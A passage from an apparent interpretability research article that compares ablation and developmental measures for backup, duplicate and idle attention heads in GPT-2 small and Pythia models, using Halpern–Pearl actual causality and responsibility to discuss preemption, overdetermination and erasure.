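| Backups in GPT-2 small | partly idle backups that also do other work | learning coefficients on name prompts alone |
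| Middle attention layers of the Chinchilla model | proportional repair mixed with erasure | results for single heads, and any developmental measure |
| Name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M | complete repair, gradual or switched | responses to partial removal, and a developmental measure |
| Induction head 1.6 | weaker duplicate, or a head that does harm when its weights change | joint ablation with 1.7, and ablation scores on code |
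| Current-token head 0.5 | proportional repair, or information available elsewhere | direct effect compared with total effect |
| Eight induction heads in the synthetic task | duplicates with saturation | single and joint learning coefficients |
| Eight layer 0 heads in Pythia-1B | duplicates or mutual backups | a joint learning coefficient |
| Heads 0.0 and 1.2, token by token | no clear match | the correlation with ablation after removing the component shared by all heads |

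Part of the missing comparison would be easy to make for head 1.6, because Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficients of heads 1.6 and 1.7 on code both separately and jointly. They did not compare the joint value with the sum of the separate values. A joint value well below that sum would show that the two heads can offset each other's changes. Duplication would then be the likely explanation, because the heads are in the same layer and so can't be successive steps, which is the main alternative.

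The GPT-2 and Pythia cases still need a developmental measurement of the heads whose loss later layers are known to compensate for. Cost is not the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues reported that computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-410M cost about $2,000 for one checkpoint, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, which has the same number of heads. Pythia-410M would be a good choice because its later components fully compensated for the loss of the name-retrieving heads. Gordon and colleagues have also computed 780,000 susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M, each covering one token in its context. Ablating the same heads on the same tokens would allow a comparison in a model with several layers.

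A more direct test would measure a primary head's coefficient twice, once normally and once with the repairing heads frozen at their usual outputs. In the models above, freezing would raise the estimate from 0.29 to 0.47 if repair is proportional and $k$ is large, but would make no difference if repair needs a switch. A rise would mean that the developmental measure shares some of ablation's tendency to understate a head's contribution when other heads compensate for it. No change would mean that the developmental measure avoids this problem.

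### Idle heads, preemption and overdetermination

Whether these measures miss working heads or count idle ones also depends on what "idle" means. One definition, which ablation applies, is that a head is idle if the output would be the same without it. This definition is simple, and it is the right one for pruning a model, since a head that meets it can be removed. But it has odd consequences in the bottle example from the first section. By this definition, Suzy did nothing in the preemption case, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, and neither thrower did anything in the overdetermination case, even though the bottle broke.

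The other answer depends on how the output actually came about. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl developed a formal version of this approach, the theory of actual causality, which McGrath and colleagues thought might help. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) sets out Halpern's modified definition. The test is whether the outcome would change without the candidate cause if some other variables, called witnesses, kept their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of witnesses makes Billy's throw a cause.

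For attention heads, this means removing the primary head while holding the backup at its normal output. The freezing experiments by Gong et al. and Gupta et al. did much the same. Holding every later component fixed gives the direct effect. On this account, the primary head was working, no matter how little performance drops when it is removed, and a completely idle backup was not.

Overdetermination gives a different result because both rocks hit the bottle. If we remove one throw and hold everything else at its actual value, the other rock still breaks the bottle. The outcome changes only if we remove both throws, so the smallest cause is the pair, and each throw is part of it. Joint ablation applies the same test to duplicate heads.

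Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turned this into a matter of degree. In an election, a voter's responsibility for the result is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's became decisive. Each of the winner's supporters therefore has a responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 win, where k is 0, and 1/6 in an 11–0 win, where k is 5. By the same rule, each of two duplicate heads that could produce the right answer alone has a responsibility of 1/2, even though its ablation score would be zero. A primary head with an idle backup has a responsibility of 1, because the backup is already inactive and nothing else has to change.

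This second answer seems closer to what researchers mean when they ask what a head does, but erasure shows that it has difficulties too. Mueller discusses a standard example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Perfect erasure has the same structure. An early head adds $x$ and a later MLP subtracts it. The output depends on the subtraction, and the subtraction depends on the head, but the output does not depend on the head.

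Halpern's definition would still count that head as a cause of the output, because removing the head while holding the MLP at $-x$ moves the output from 0 to $-x$. That may be literally correct, but it treats the head as contributing to the output even though the MLP always cancels its contribution. The definition gives a more sensible result for the boulder, because a hiker who ducks when no boulder falls also lives. For almost any head, a researcher could probably find some combination of the model's thousands of components to freeze as witnesses so that removing the head changes the exact value of a logit. The definition is more useful for a coarser outcome, such as whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John".

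Frozen combinations may also be states that the network never reaches by itself, the same worry Rushing and Nanda raised about ablation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviewed a refinement that accounts for how normal a situation is, because normality affects which events people call causes. A similar refinement could give less weight to extreme internal states, but researchers would first need a measure of what is normal for a network. The philosophy is also unsettled. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, noted that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" remain elusive, and argued that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition both violate a principle they should satisfy.

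Mueller defended the simpler, counterfactual approach as the most practical one for neural networks, where researchers can alter any component. He thought the remedy was to vary more than one component and more than one kind of input. One could object that the bottle examples don't apply, because a head's effect is a matter of degree, so partial causes should still show up. Mueller replied that researchers usually keep only the components above a chosen threshold, which turns a graded effect into a yes or no. This answers the objection well for circuit studies that report only a list of heads, but less well for the comparisons above, which use the size of the joint and single effects.

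The choice of data matters under both answers. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geography words, another detects politics words, and both help a third to predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, the first two could look like duplicates, although they do different things on wider text. Heads 1.6 and 1.7 might be such a pair, with one more specialized in code. The backups in GPT-2 small likewise look nearly idle only on the name task, so a claim that a head is idle is incomplete unless it names the data.

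In the illustrative models, each duplicate head is part of the cause on Halpern's account, so duplicates are not idle. Their separate coefficients mislead only if someone adds them or takes two high values as evidence that both heads are necessary. A perfectly idle backup has a coefficient of zero, so a developmental measure does not overcount it but does miss what it could do. The inert head is the clear false positive, because its coefficient can be as high as a useful head's even though removing it changes nothing and it carries no information about the input.

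No documented case has been shown to be an inert head. Head 1.6 is not inert, because it contributes when 1.7 is ablated. Researchers can check other heads by measuring how much each one's output varies between inputs. If the output hardly varies, mean ablation will have almost no effect, and a high coefficient would reflect only the damage that changes to the weights could do. If the output does vary but ablating the head alone has no effect, the better next step is to ablate it together with its likely partners.
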